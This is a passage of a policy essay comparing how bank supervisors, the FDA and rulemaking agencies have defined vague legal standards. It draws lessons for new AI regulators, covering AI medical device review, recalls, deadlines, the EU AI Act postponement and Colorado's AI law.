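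The new text covers traditional models and simpler kinds of AI, but a footnote excludes generative AI and agentic AI, which acts with some independence, as "novel and rapidly evolving". It covers a machine-learning model that scores loan applications, for example, but not an agent that reads the application, requests documents from the customer and recommends a decision. Under the footnote, a bank's general risk management should guide how it controls such tools. It makes sense not to apply fifteen-year-old methods to agents without checking that they work, but the exclusion leaves banks with the least specific guidance for the systems that they and their examiners understand least.

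The agencies have been trying to fill the gap. In April they said they would ask for information on banks' use of AI. On 1 May Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said she expected other risk-management and governance practices to support the adoption of generative and agentic AI, according to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*. A separate framework from the OCC (2026) helps examiners evaluate banks' use of what the agency calls "Super Intelligence", including agents. It covers human oversight, testing and independent challenge, and includes illustrative risk tiers. In October Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) reported in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that banking regulators were stepping up efforts to contain AI risks.

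### Checking predictions about AI

A frontier developer that estimates its own model's risk has much the same incentive to understate it as a German bank. Under the FRONTIER Act's test, which weighs benefits against catastrophic risk, a lower risk estimate makes a model easier to approve. The banks with the least capital to spare understated risk the most, so an AI regulator might look most closely at developers that are short of money or falling behind their rivals.

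However, the regulator would have far fewer outcomes to check. If a developer put the annual chance of a catastrophe at 0.1 per cent and the true figure were 1 per cent, there would still be a 90 per cent chance of ten years without one, compared with 99 per cent if the developer were right. The regulator could therefore learn almost nothing from those ten years about which figure was correct, and the models would have changed many times in the meantime.

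Smaller failures are common enough to count. If a developer predicts that its safeguards will let through one dangerous request in 1,000, testers can send 3,000 and expect about three successes. Thirty would show that the prediction was wrong for that kind of attack. Behn and colleagues made the same comparison with loans, and an agency with modest skills could commission such testing for AI. Such testing works less well when attackers invent new methods, and someone still has to judge how likely a given failure rate makes a catastrophe.

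An agency can also compare estimates without knowing the right answer. Mariathasan and Merrouche mention that Britain's financial regulator once asked several banks to assess the same portfolio and got a wide range of capital requirements. An AI office could ask several evaluators to assess the same model. If one estimates a 1 per cent chance that the model gives useful help with a bioweapon and another estimates 20 per cent, at least one method needs improvement. The office could also look for decisions that reveal what a company believes, as the German interest rates did. If a developer reports that a model poses little risk but lets only a few of its own staff use it, an inspector should ask why.

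Capital has no close equivalent in AI safety. A bank's capital absorbs losses from causes that nobody predicted, so a bank that underestimates its risks has less capital to absorb losses, but rarely none. Insurance could compensate some victims of an AI accident, but it can't recover stolen model weights. The Basel floor is easier to copy. A regulator could require every frontier developer to have two employees approve any copying of a model's weights, even if the developer estimates that the risk of theft is close to zero.

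## How did the FDA define safety for devices, software and AI?

Unlike bank supervisors, who could count defaults, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often has to judge a medical device before doctors have used it on many patients. Since 1976 the legal standard has been "reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness", which is as open-ended as anything in the new AI laws. The FDA has spent fifty years defining what that standard requires, and New York's DIGIT office has just started similar work. More than 1,300 AI products have reached the market under the FDA's definitions.

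### What counts as reasonable assurance

Congress gave the FDA primary authority over devices after a series of well-publicised failures, as Stern recounts in *Essays in the Economics of Health Care and the Regulation of Medical Technology* (2014). The 1976 law sorted devices into three classes by risk:

| Class | Examples | What the maker usually has to show before selling it |
|---|---|---|
| I (low risk) | Tongue depressors, stethoscopes | Nothing about the particular device, though general rules on manufacturing and labelling apply |
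| II (moderate risk) | Hearing aids, most AI imaging software | "Substantial equivalence" to a device already legally on the market |
| III (high risk) | Pacemakers, replacement heart valves | Reasonable assurance that this device is safe and effective, usually with clinical data |

The FDA's regulation on evidence, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), requires reviewers to consider who will use the device and under what conditions, how reliable it is, and whether its probable benefits outweigh probable injuries. That last factor resembles the FRONTIER Act's test for catastrophic risk. But the FDA may rely only on "valid scientific evidence", which ranges from controlled trials to well-documented case histories and excludes isolated case reports and unsupported opinions. Qualified experts must be able to conclude "fairly and responsibly" from the evidence that the device works. The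 regulation specifies what kind of evidence counts but lets the FDA's reviewers decide how much is enough, so how well it works depends on their ability.

Class III devices go through this full review, called premarket approval, but they make up only about 1 per cent of the devices the FDA regulates each year. Most of the others that need a review take a route called 510(k), after a section of the statute. The maker picks an earlier device, called the predicate, and shows that the new one has the same intended use. If the technology differs, the maker must also show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and raises no different questions of safety. (For decades some older types of high-risk device used this route too.)

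The 510(k) route suits an agency with few experts, because reviewers can compare a new device with an older one, called the predicate, without deciding how safe a device must be. But this comparison can also preserve a weak standard, since the predicate may itself have reached the market by comparison with something older. The Supreme Court said in 1996 that the process focuses on equivalence rather than safety.

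### A program that looks for bleeding in the brain

When a moderate-risk device has no suitable predicate, its maker can use a third route, De Novo. The FDA assesses the device on its own merits and writes requirements for later devices of that type. In February 2018 the FDA used this route to authorise ContaCT, a program that looks for blocked brain arteries on scans and alerts a stroke specialist. Its maker, Viz.ai, had tested it on 300 scans.

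Later that year the FDA cleared BriefCase, from the Israeli company Aidoc, through 510(k) with ContaCT as the predicate. BriefCase checks scans for bleeding in the brain and moves suspicious ones up the radiologist's queue. The FDA treated the two programs' intended use as the same, even though a bleed is a different condition from a blocked artery, because both flag urgent scans for a specialist who still reads every scan.

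Aidoc ran BriefCase on about 200 old scans and compared the results with radiologists' readings. The program flagged about 94 per cent of the scans with a bleed and correctly did not flag about 92 per cent of the scans without one. The target for each was 80 per cent. Because the sample was small, the true detection rate could plausibly have been 87 per cent.

Suppose a hospital uses a program with those measured rates on 1,000 scans, 100 of which show a bleed. The program flags 94 scans with a bleed and 72 scans without one, and misses six bleeds. Those six patients may wait longer than they would have without the software, because the radiologist reads the 166 flagged scans first. The test on old scans can't show whether patients as a group get treated sooner or survive more often, whether radiologists become less careful with unflagged scans, or how well the program works with this hospital's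 scanners.

*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* puts radiology's share of AI devices at 78 per cent, and argues that 510(k) lets gaps in evidence spread along chains of predicates. A test on old scans may be a reasonable first requirement for a program that only reorders a queue, but it is weaker evidence that the program helps patients, which is the claim hospitals care about.

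### The Therac-25

The FDA first learned how badly equivalence could fit software from the Therac-25, a radiation machine. It had let the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), sell the machine as equivalent to earlier ones. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses to six people, some of whom died, according to *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993).

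The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a much stronger electron beam at a metal target in front of the patient. At a clinic in Tyler, Texas, in 1986, an operator chose X-rays by mistake and corrected the entry within seconds. The software registered only part of the correction and fired the strong beam with no target in the way. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had the same software error, but separate circuits stopped the beam and nobody had noticed the error. AECL, the manufacturer, had left those circuits out of the Therac-25 and relied on the software. Because the two machines did the same job, comparing their functions would not have revealed that the Therac-25 lacked this protection.

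With the operator's help, the Tyler clinic's physicist worked out how to reproduce the fault. FDA staff had little experience with software, but they asked AECL for its software specifications and test plan. The replies suggested that the company had very little of either. A regulator doesn't need to be able to read code to ask for those documents or to see that their absence is a problem.

The FDA declared the machine defective in May 1986 and rejected several of AECL's repair plans as inadequate. But hospitals kept using it, and in January 1987 a different software error caused another overdose, in Yakima, Washington. The FDA then recommended that hospitals stop routine treatment with it. That February, after talks with the FDA and the machine's users, AECL announced changes that included a hardware circuit to halt the beam after one pulse if it detected an unsafe level of radiation. Leveson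 and Turner describe this circuit as independent protection against a wide range of hardware failures and software errors. It could protect patients from software errors nobody had found yet, much as the Basel floor on bank capital limits the harm from undiscovered errors in a bank's risk model.

Leveson and Turner thought the FDA responded impressively once it got involved, given how new the problem was. That seems fair to its staff, but more than nine months passed between the finding of a defect and the advice to stop using the machine. Leveson points out in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the accidents, so only partial information survives about how AECL managed and checked its software.

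### Guidance, fees and specialists

The FDA drafted its first policy on software in 1987 and published instructions for its reviewers in 1991. It issued guidance for manufacturers in 1998, updated it in 2005, and then left it unchanged for 18 years while smartphones and modern machine learning arrived. The replacement, the FDA's *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023), mostly calls for documents that a competent developer would produce anyway, so it adds little work for good companies, and it would have caught AECL.

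Device makers have paid the FDA fees for reviews since 2002, and the current five-year agreement is worth about $1.8 billion. In fiscal 2025 the standard fee was about $24,000 for a 510(k) submission and $541,000 for premarket approval. In return the FDA accepts performance goals, such as deciding on nearly all 510(k) submissions within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the company. It negotiates these goals with the fee-paying companies, which have an obvious interest in speed. *Review Times and Adverse Events for Cardiovascular Devices* (Stern, Kramer and colleagues, 2017) found that high-risk heart devices with shorter reviews had more frequent reports of harm. This is only a correlation, but it is a reason not to assume that a fast review is a good one.

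The FDA also hired specialists and in 2020 brought many of them together in a Digital Health Center of Excellence. The speakers who presented its latest software guidance in March 2026 came from separate divisions for digital health policy and technology assessment (slides by Faruq and Deoras, 2026, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*). Few of the new AI offices could staff either division.

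An agency can lose this capacity much faster than it builds it. In February 2025 the Trump administration dismissed many recently hired FDA employees, including device reviewers who worked on AI, and within days asked some of them to return. In April it cut about 3,500 jobs across the agency, though it said it would spare reviewers. There is little evidence of how the cuts affected device reviews. AlvaMed's *MedTech Market Uncertainty Playbook* (2025), from a consultancy that advises device makers, attributes renewed strain partly to staffing losses, but also mentions anecdotal reports of some AI software getting through review faster than traditional devices. The FDA had not yet published its average review times for 2025.

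### Clear criteria and faster approval

Stern's *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) found that the first companies to bring a new type of high-risk device to the FDA spent 7.2 months (34 per cent) longer in review than the companies that followed them. For new drugs, earlier research had found a small advantage in being first.

Stern's 2014 version, which covers 847 approved devices, tested whether reviews are slow because reviewers need time to understand a new technology. It looked at heart devices that were new to the FDA's classification but worked much like something the agency had already approved, and found that their reviews were still slow. Once the analysis accounted for a new classification, new technology added no measurable delay. However, that estimate has a margin of error of about 11 months either way, so it can't rule out that unfamiliar technology matters a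 good deal.

The FDA's failure to say what evidence it wanted seems to have mattered more. It received the first application for a drug-coated stent, a tube that holds an artery open, in 2002, but didn't publish criteria for judging these stents until 2008, after it had approved four. Their average review time then fell from 15.4 months to 8.8. Stern matched nine types of heart device with similar devices that got no guidance, and estimated that published criteria cut review times by 6.1 months, or about 41 per cent.

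Only 15 applications came after the guidance, and the FDA chose when to write it, probably once its reviewers felt confident, so they might have sped up anyway. Still, the result suggests that an AI office could save companies months by telling them which tests to run and how to report them. It also supports Schuett and colleagues' plan to start with broad principles and write specific rules later, since the FDA wrote these criteria after learning from several applications. The early applicants faced delays while the FDA learned. Delay cost a pioneer roughly 7 per cent of the total expense of bringing a device to market, and small companies were less likely to go first.

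### When can a doctor "independently review the basis"?

In 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act removed some software from the FDA's jurisdiction. Under the Act, a program that advises health professionals is not a device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. It must work from medical information, and it must support or provide recommendations to a professional. It must also be intended to let that person "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

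A program that meets all four criteria needs no FDA review, so the definition of an adequate explanation determines whether anyone in government checks the program for safety. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA interpreted the exemption narrowly. Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance* found the exemption significantly narrower than in the 2019 draft, and McDermott's *FDA Issues Final Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance* warned that many products previously counted as exempt would now face oversight. Under the guidance, a program was a device if it gave one recommendation instead of a list, or a risk score for a specific disease. Critics objected that Congress had not written these limits into the law.

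The FDA loosened the guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January. According to FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a program that gives a specific output still fails the third condition, but the agency does not intend to enforce the law if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions. Small changes can put a program back under review:

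| The FDA does not intend to regulate a program that | But it will regulate one that also |
|---|---|
| Predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts an event in the next 24 hours, or uses genetic data with no established relevance |
| Recommends an antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics | Analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
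| Summarises a radiologist's written findings and suggests a diagnosis | Analyses the image itself |

Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, wonder why the FDA declined to enforce the statute rather than widening its reading of it, and observe that the agency can withdraw this leniency later. Non-enforcement may also be safer in court. Since *Loper Bright*, judges decide for themselves what a statute means, but they rarely review a decision not to enforce one, a principle the Supreme Court set out in a 1985 case about the FDA. Gonzalez and Newberger call it unusual that the public had no chance to comment on the January changes, and they question whether the agency put innovation ahead of patients' safety.

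Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA has not defined "clinically appropriate" or said which decisions are too urgent for a doctor to review the software's reasoning. The FDA's examples treat a 24-hour prediction as too urgent and a 90-day one as acceptable, so developers have to guess whether a seven-day prediction is acceptable.

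FDA recommends giving doctors a plain-language account of the program's inputs, the data behind it, its general method and the results of clinical studies, so that they can review the basis for its advice. It also recommends that the program point out missing or unexpected data about the patient. Suppose one program picks an antibiotic by following a published guideline, and another uses a neural network trained on two million patient records. A doctor can retrace the first program's steps. For the second, the doctor can learn where the records came from and how often the program was right, but not why it chose this drug for this patient. The guidance lists "AI/ML techniques" among the methods a developer might summarise, but Covington notes that it doesn't directly address how AI products could meet the four conditions.

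The statutory test also depends on what the software is intended to do, which may differ from how doctors use it. In a 2023 experiment with 457 American clinicians, a deliberately biased AI model made their diagnoses about 11 percentage points less accurate, and showing them an explanation of the model's output didn't significantly help. The FDA considers this danger, called automation bias, when it assesses how automated a program is and how urgent the decision is. A developer could measure it by giving 100 doctors some wrong recommendations and counting how many they catch, much as Kleimann's designers watched people read bank notices.

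### Approving updates before they exist

A company that significantly changes a cleared device normally has to submit it again, which is awkward for a developer that wants to retrain an AI program every few months. In December 2022 Congress let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes a company plans to make. If an update stays within the plan, the company can release it without another submission.

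The FDA finalised guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024. In a plan, the company describes each change it intends to make, explains how it will make and test the change, and assesses the benefits and risks. For a program that detects brain bleeds, the plan might allow retraining on new scans, as long as the new version catches at least 93 per cent of the bleeds in a test set. It could also allow the program to work with a new brand of scanner. It could not allow the program to start detecting tumours, because that would be a new use.

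This turns an open standard into a specific rule written for one product. The company knows what it may do, and the reviewer has to understand the test only once. But a version that falls short of the required accuracy can pass by luck. If the test set contains 200 bleeds and a retrained version's true detection rate is only 90 per cent, it has about a 10 per cent chance of scoring 93 per cent or better. If the company trains ten such versions and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 65 per cent. A careful reviewer would limit the number of attempts or require fresh scans each time. A reviewer without statistical training might approve the plan as written.

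The approach also requires a company to know what it will change. The maker of a scan reader usually knows this, but a frontier developer often can't say what its next model will be able to do. A similar plan would therefore work better for a frontier developer's routine changes, such as a new filter, than for a new model.

In 2017 the FDA invited nine companies, including Apple, Fitbit and Roche, into a pilot called precertification. It wanted to assess a developer's overall quality and then give its software a lighter review or, for low-risk products, none. This would have let a short-staffed agency check one company instead of, say, fifty products. In September 2022 the FDA concluded that the approach would need new legislation, because its existing powers were designed for individual devices. The five years of work produced useful lessons but no new route to market. A legislature that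 wants an AI agency to license or rate developers should therefore grant that power explicitly before the agency designs a programme around it.

### Recalls of AI devices

Recalls offer a rough check on whether the FDA's reviews catch bad products. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices against the FDA's recall database in November 2024 and found 182 recalls involving 60 devices. Wrong diagnoses or measurements accounted for 109 of the recalls. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices.

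Devices whose public summaries reported no clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjusting for the type of company, year of clearance and medical specialty. A test on old data was enough to count as validation. Publicly traded companies made 53 per cent of the devices but accounted for 92 per cent of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch early. The companies may also sell more units, which gives users more chances to find a fault. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the numbers.

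A follow-up study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), makes the link between missing clinical evidence and recalls look weaker. It covered 903 devices, of which companies had recalled 43. They had recalled 7.8 per cent of devices without a clinical study and 2.6 per cent of those with one. But the sample included scanners and other machines that contain AI, and companies had recalled 12.1 per cent of those, compared with 2.1 per cent of software sold alone. After adjusting for this and many other factors, the study estimated that a typical AI-equipped radiology machine's chance of being recalled within a year was 4.9 per cent without a clinical study and 3.7 per cent with one. The uncertainty ranges for these two estimates overlap almost completely.

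Recalls also miss the failures that would matter most for a program like BriefCase. If it caught 90 bleeds in 100 instead of 94, a hospital would probably never notice, and nobody would recall it. To detect the difference, someone would have to keep comparing its flags with the final diagnoses at many hospitals.

### Learning by doing, or a low bar?

The best evidence in the FDA's favour comes from its strictest route. Grennan and Town's *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* uses data on stents to compare the US with the EU, which required less testing before sale. The extra US testing delayed products but gave doctors valuable information about which ones worked. In their model, US policy was indistinguishable from the best available policy, while the EU would have gained from more testing. Better monitoring after sale could improve on both policies.

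However, the Cato Institute's *Regulating the Innovators* summarises research by Parker Rogers on the costs of device approval, and concludes that deregulation can make products safer as well as speed up innovation. One possible reason is that federal approval of a high-risk device blocks many injury lawsuits, so a company that moves to a lighter route is more exposed to them. The FDA also tends to relax the rules for devices it understands well, so this conclusion is weak support for starting with light rules for unfamiliar AI.

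Neither finding does much to justify the 510(k) route, which nearly all AI devices take. In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, concluded that a test of equivalence could not be turned into a test of safety and effectiveness. It recommended replacing the route, but the FDA kept it. By then the agency had far more software expertise than in 1986, and it has used this to ask better questions in 510(k) reviews. But Congress wrote "substantial equivalence" into the statute, and since 1997 it has also told the FDA to request only the information it needs to decide whether a device meets that test. A reviewer who wants a trial on patient outcomes before clearing a brain-scan program may have no legal basis for demanding one.

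## How long does the defining take, and what applies meanwhile?

The FDA took six years to publish its criteria for drug-coated stents, even though it had far more experts than a new AI office will have. Agencies usually finish a rule faster than that once they have proposed it, but reaching a proposal can take much longer. Whether companies have any obligation in the meantime depends on whether the legislature delayed the duty until the regulator defines it.

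### Has procedure made rulemaking slow?

American lawyers use the word "ossification" for the complaint that procedure has made rulemaking rigid. In *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process*, McGarity (1992) blamed Congress, the White House and above all the courts, which had begun in the 1970s to demand much longer explanations. Agencies responded by building huge records to survive a lawsuit, or by avoiding rulemaking altogether. McGarity thought a rule that once took a year or two might take five by 1992.

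Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, checked this against nearly 2,800 rules that the Interior Department proposed between 1950 and 1990. Up to 1975, the department finished about 80 per cent of its rules within 200 days of proposing them. After that, it finished about 40 per cent within 200 days, 65 per cent within a year and 90 per cent within two years. Rulemaking did slow down, but only 17 rules in the whole period took as long as McGarity's five-year rule.

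Some of the extra time went into better explanations. In 1959 the National Park Service could deal with every comment on a rule in one sentence saying it had considered "all relevant matters presented". It wrote nearly 6,000 words in reply to comments on a 1986 rule about signs and structures in a park opposite the White House.

Pierce (2012) replies in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* that these figures do not undermine McGarity's claim. The figures start when the agency publishes a proposal, so they miss the years of drafting before it and any rule that officials never dared to propose. Many of Interior's rules also concern parks and public land, so they are a poor guide to AI. Its endangered species rules are probably a better guide, because they depend on disputed science and attract lawsuits. After 1973, the department finished slightly under 60 per cent of its endangered species rules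 within a year, compared with nearly all its other wildlife rules.

The wait for a proposal depends heavily on how the statute is worded. When Congress ordered the Interior Department to write a rule, a draft appeared within a year in nearly half of cases. When Congress only allowed a rule, fewer than one in five statutes had produced a draft after two years. Yackee and Yackee (2019) matched statutes to rules at several federal agencies over forty years and found that many grants of power never led to a binding rule at all. New York's DIGIT office, which may make rules "as needed", has the kind of power that agencies often leave unused. (Procedure is probably not the obstacle there. In *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states* (2025), the same two researchers surveyed 1,460 state agency leaders and found that their agencies still issue numerous rules.)

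### Do deadlines help?

Legislators who want a definition quickly usually put a deadline in the statute, but agencies usually miss it. Sylvester (2024) reports that federal agencies missed more than 1,400 statutory deadlines between 1995 and 2014, over half of those Congress set. The R Street Institute (2018), the think tank that produced the count, expects officials to reply that they face more demands than they can manage and have to choose among them. According to figures in *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation* (Wu, 2025), agencies finished an average of 386 days late, and 508 days late for significant actions. If the official who would run the FRONTIER Act were 508 days late, rules due 180 days after enactment would arrive almost two years after it.

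Deadlines do speed agencies up modestly, according to *Deadlines in Administrative Law* (Gersen and O'Connell 2008). *Regulatory Delay and Rulemaking Deadlines* (Lavertu and Yackee 2014) found that agencies were more likely to finish a proposed rule if it had a deadline, but that they overshot their own published target dates by more than they did for rules without one. Companies should therefore rely less on an agency's target date when Congress has set a deadline.

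Someone harmed by the delay can ask a court to order the agency to act, though the court can't supply the engineers the agency needs to meet a new deadline. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay*, courts dismiss the case if Congress let the agency decide whether to regulate, and otherwise step in only if the delay is unreasonable or unlawful.

### Dodd-Frank after six years

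The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, which included the Volcker Rule, required about 400 rules, which the law firm Davis Polk tracked. PYMNTS's *Just 5% of Dodd-Frank Rules Finished; More Agencies Likely to Miss Deadlines* reported the firm's figures in 2011. Davis Polk published its *Dodd-Frank Two-Year Anniversary Progress Report* in 2012 and further reports in 2013, 2014 and 2016.

| Date | Required rules finished | Share |
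|---|---|---|
| End of April 2011 | | 5.4% |
| July 2012 | 123 of 398 | 30.9% |
| July 2013 | 158 of 398 | 39.7% |
| July 2014 | 208 of 398 | 52.3% |
| July 2016 | 274 of 390 | 70.3% |

Six years after the Act, regulators had not even proposed 80 of the rules. As some of the legislators involved later argued, many of the deadlines were unrealistic. The same few agencies had to write hundreds of rules at once.

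The differences between agencies are more useful for judging the effect of expertise. By July 2014 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) had finished 50 of its 60 rules, while the SEC had finished 42 of 95 and the bank regulators 70 of 135, according to Fortune's *Four years on, Dodd-Frank is still unfinished* (2014). The CFTC was by far the smallest of these agencies, so a shortage of staff can't be the main reason the others were behind. Its chairman had made finishing the rules a priority, but its staff then had to issue dozens of letters excusing companies from parts of those rules or giving them more time, which suggests the CFTC finished some rules too soon.

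### Forty years to sort out old devices

When Congress set up medical device regulation in 1976, it couldn't expect the FDA to review every high-risk product already on sale. So it let companies keep selling these products, and bring new versions to market through the lighter 510(k) route, until the FDA either demanded full evidence for that type of device or moved it to a lower class. Congress meant this to be temporary. In 1990, many types were still undecided, and Congress gave the FDA until December 1995 to order companies to submit what they knew about those devices.

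The Government Accountability Office found in 2009 that the FDA still hadn't finished deciding which high-risk devices needed full evidence. Between 2003 and 2007, the agency had cleared 228 submissions for high-risk devices through the lighter route. Artificial hips with a metal ball in a metal socket were one of the undecided types. In 2005 the FDA cleared one such hip, made by a Johnson & Johnson company, without a clinical trial. The company recalled it in 2010, after surgeons had implanted about 93,000 worldwide and an unusually high number of patients had needed a second operation. A trial might have missed the problem, but manufacturers didn't have to run one for forty years, until the FDA required full evidence for metal-on-metal hips in 2016.

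The FDA had plenty of staff who understood hip implants. But it also had new products to review, and the companies waiting for those decisions pressed harder than anyone did for a decision on the old devices. The temporary arrangement suited the manufacturers of the old devices, who could already sell them and had nothing to gain from a decision.

### Europe postpones its high-risk duties

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024. Its duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and lending, were due to start on 2 August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products a year later. Harmonised standards were to define "appropriate" accuracy and robustness for companies. The Commission requested these standards from the European standards bodies in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025, but they were late. The Commission also missed the Act's deadline of 2 February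 2026 for publishing guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, according to Foxxe Labs' *EU Commission Delays Critical AI Act High-Risk System Guidance for Second Time* (2026).

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that included changes to the Act. CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* explains that the high-risk duties would originally have started six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other guidance were ready, and by a fixed date at the latest. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) describes how legislators dropped the link to standards and guidance and kept the fixed dates. The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), sets the start dates at 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products.

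Fixed dates are easier to plan for, and they remove a reason for companies on the standards committees to work slowly. But if the standards are late again, the duties will start without them unless legislators postpone the duties a second time. The first postponement appeared in the EU's official journal only nine days before the old deadline, which Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* (2026) calls the very last minute. A company that had paid to comply on time gained little over a competitor that had counted on a delay, so both may see less reason to prepare on time for 2027.

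The postponement also has a lasting effect, because a system already on the market when the duties begin stays exempt until its design changes significantly, and the company can keep selling new copies of it. A vendor that launches a hiring program in November 2027 could sell it to private employers for years without meeting the high-risk requirements, which would have applied from the start under the old date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The exemption also gives vendors a reason to avoid major improvements, including ones that would make their programs safer.

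### Colorado's law that never started

Colorado's 2024 AI Act required companies to use "reasonable care" to protect people from discrimination by AI systems in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 with open reservations and asked legislators to revise it before its planned start in February 2026. They failed to agree on amendments and instead delayed the start to 30 June 2026.

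The AI company xAI sued on 9 April 2026, arguing in part that designing a model is protected speech. The National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026) recounts what followed. The US Justice Department moved to join the case on 24 April, its first intervention against a state AI law. Three days later a federal court suspended enforcement after xAI and Colorado's attorney general jointly asked it to. In May, Polis signed the replacement, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 and drops the duty to prevent discrimination.

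Nobody established what "reasonable care" required of a company using AI under Colorado's first law. The attorney general's draft rules instead define the terms of its replacement. During the two and a half years between the first law and the start of the second, companies had no AI-specific duty in this area, but they still had to obey ordinary discrimination law. Lathrop GPM (2026) notes that developers and users of these systems can still be liable under it.

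### When is ignorance to blame?

One test of whether a lack of expertise caused a delay is whether fifty more engineers would have shortened it. In Colorado, they would have made almost no difference, because the dispute was about whether the state should impose the duty at all. They might have helped the FDA with its old devices, but only if its managers had assigned them to that work.

Limited technical capacity seems to explain only part of Europe's delay. Writing a standard for the robustness of machine learning is technically difficult, and more experts would probably have sped it up. But the legislators who postponed the duties also blamed delays in designating national authorities to enforce them, which doesn't require AI expertise. Companies had also lobbied for a postponement, and the late standards gave them a good argument.

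Agencies also sometimes delay on purpose. Potter (2017), in *Slow-Rolling, Fast-Tracking, and the Pace of Bureaucratic Decisions in Rulemaking*, studied more than 11,000 rules and found that agencies hurry when the political climate favours them and wait when it doesn't. Bertelli and Doherty (2019), in *Setting the Regulatory Agenda*, consider both politics and capacity, and find that agencies often miss the statutory deadline but finish before the next major election. A new AI office that produces nothing for two years may therefore be short of experts or waiting for a friendlier Congress. Its hiring records and unpublished drafts would help show which.

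Outside review alone is harder to blame for slow rulemaking. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) cites a study of 150 EPA rules that found barely any link between White House review and how long a rule took.

### What companies must do in the gap

Sometimes a statute applies before any standard defines its terms. The package that postponed Europe's high-risk duties also banned AI systems that can foreseeably generate sexual images of real people without their consent, unless the provider has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, little more than four months after the law came into force, with no harmonised standard to define that phrase. Legislators listed examples, such as filters and training a model to refuse, and indicated that safeguards should match the state of the art. Providers have to work out the rest and risk a fine if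 they guess wrong. The EU could evidently start an open-ended duty without a standard when its legislators thought the harm was urgent enough.

In New York and California, most of what a developer must do comes from its own published framework until somebody defines more. Old guidance can also stay in place long after the technology has moved on, as the FDA's 2005 software guidance did for 18 years. Some AI-specific duties don't apply yet, but other law does. European employers using AI to hire people, for example, still have to follow data protection and equality law. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, notes that other transparency duties, such as those covering deepfakes, were not postponed.

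A company that already faces fines under a vague statute wants the agency to say quickly what counts as compliance. If the duty can't start until the agency acts, as with the FRONTIER Act's requirement to retain an independent verification organisation, the company gains from delay. Legislators can change that incentive by writing a default that applies if the agency is late.

### A two-year rule and an eight-month test

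In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a model can work out what to do in unfamiliar, game-like environments. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people could solve every environment and the best models scored under 1 per cent. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

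Suppose an agency had proposed in March that any model scoring above 50 per cent on this test must undergo extra safety checks. The threshold would have looked distant, but a model had passed it by November. At the Interior Department's pace after 1975, the agency would have had slightly less than an even chance of finishing the rule by then. New York's attorney general took 25 months to issue final rules under the SAFE for Kids Act. The proposed rule would also have had to specify the test setup, because the same model scored 100 per cent with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models.

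Some AI rules go out of date more slowly. A requirement for two employees to approve any copying of model weights would have been as useful in November as in March, though by then the agency might have had to clarify that an AI agent doesn't count as an employee. Rules about who may do what inside a company depend much less on test scores than rules that try to identify dangerous models. An agency with few staff could finish the first kind in an ordinary rulemaking and keep the second in a document that is easier to revise.

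### The case for waiting

A rule written in March on the assumption that models couldn't handle unfamiliar environments would have been wrong by November, and correcting it would have taken another rulemaking. Companies that had already paid to comply might have opposed the correction. Colorado's delays at least let the state replace its 2024 law before thousands of companies had built systems around it.

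Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on how much the agency learns and how long a mistake lasts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agency has a 40 per cent chance of writing the right rule today, that it takes five years to correct a wrong rule, and that a wrong rule is no better than none. Over six years, acting now gives the public an average of 3 years under the right rule. Waiting a year raises that average to 3.5 years if the agency's chance of getting the rule right rises to 70 per cent, but lowers it to 2.5 years if the chance rises only to 50 per cent. At 60 per cent, waiting and acting now give the same average.

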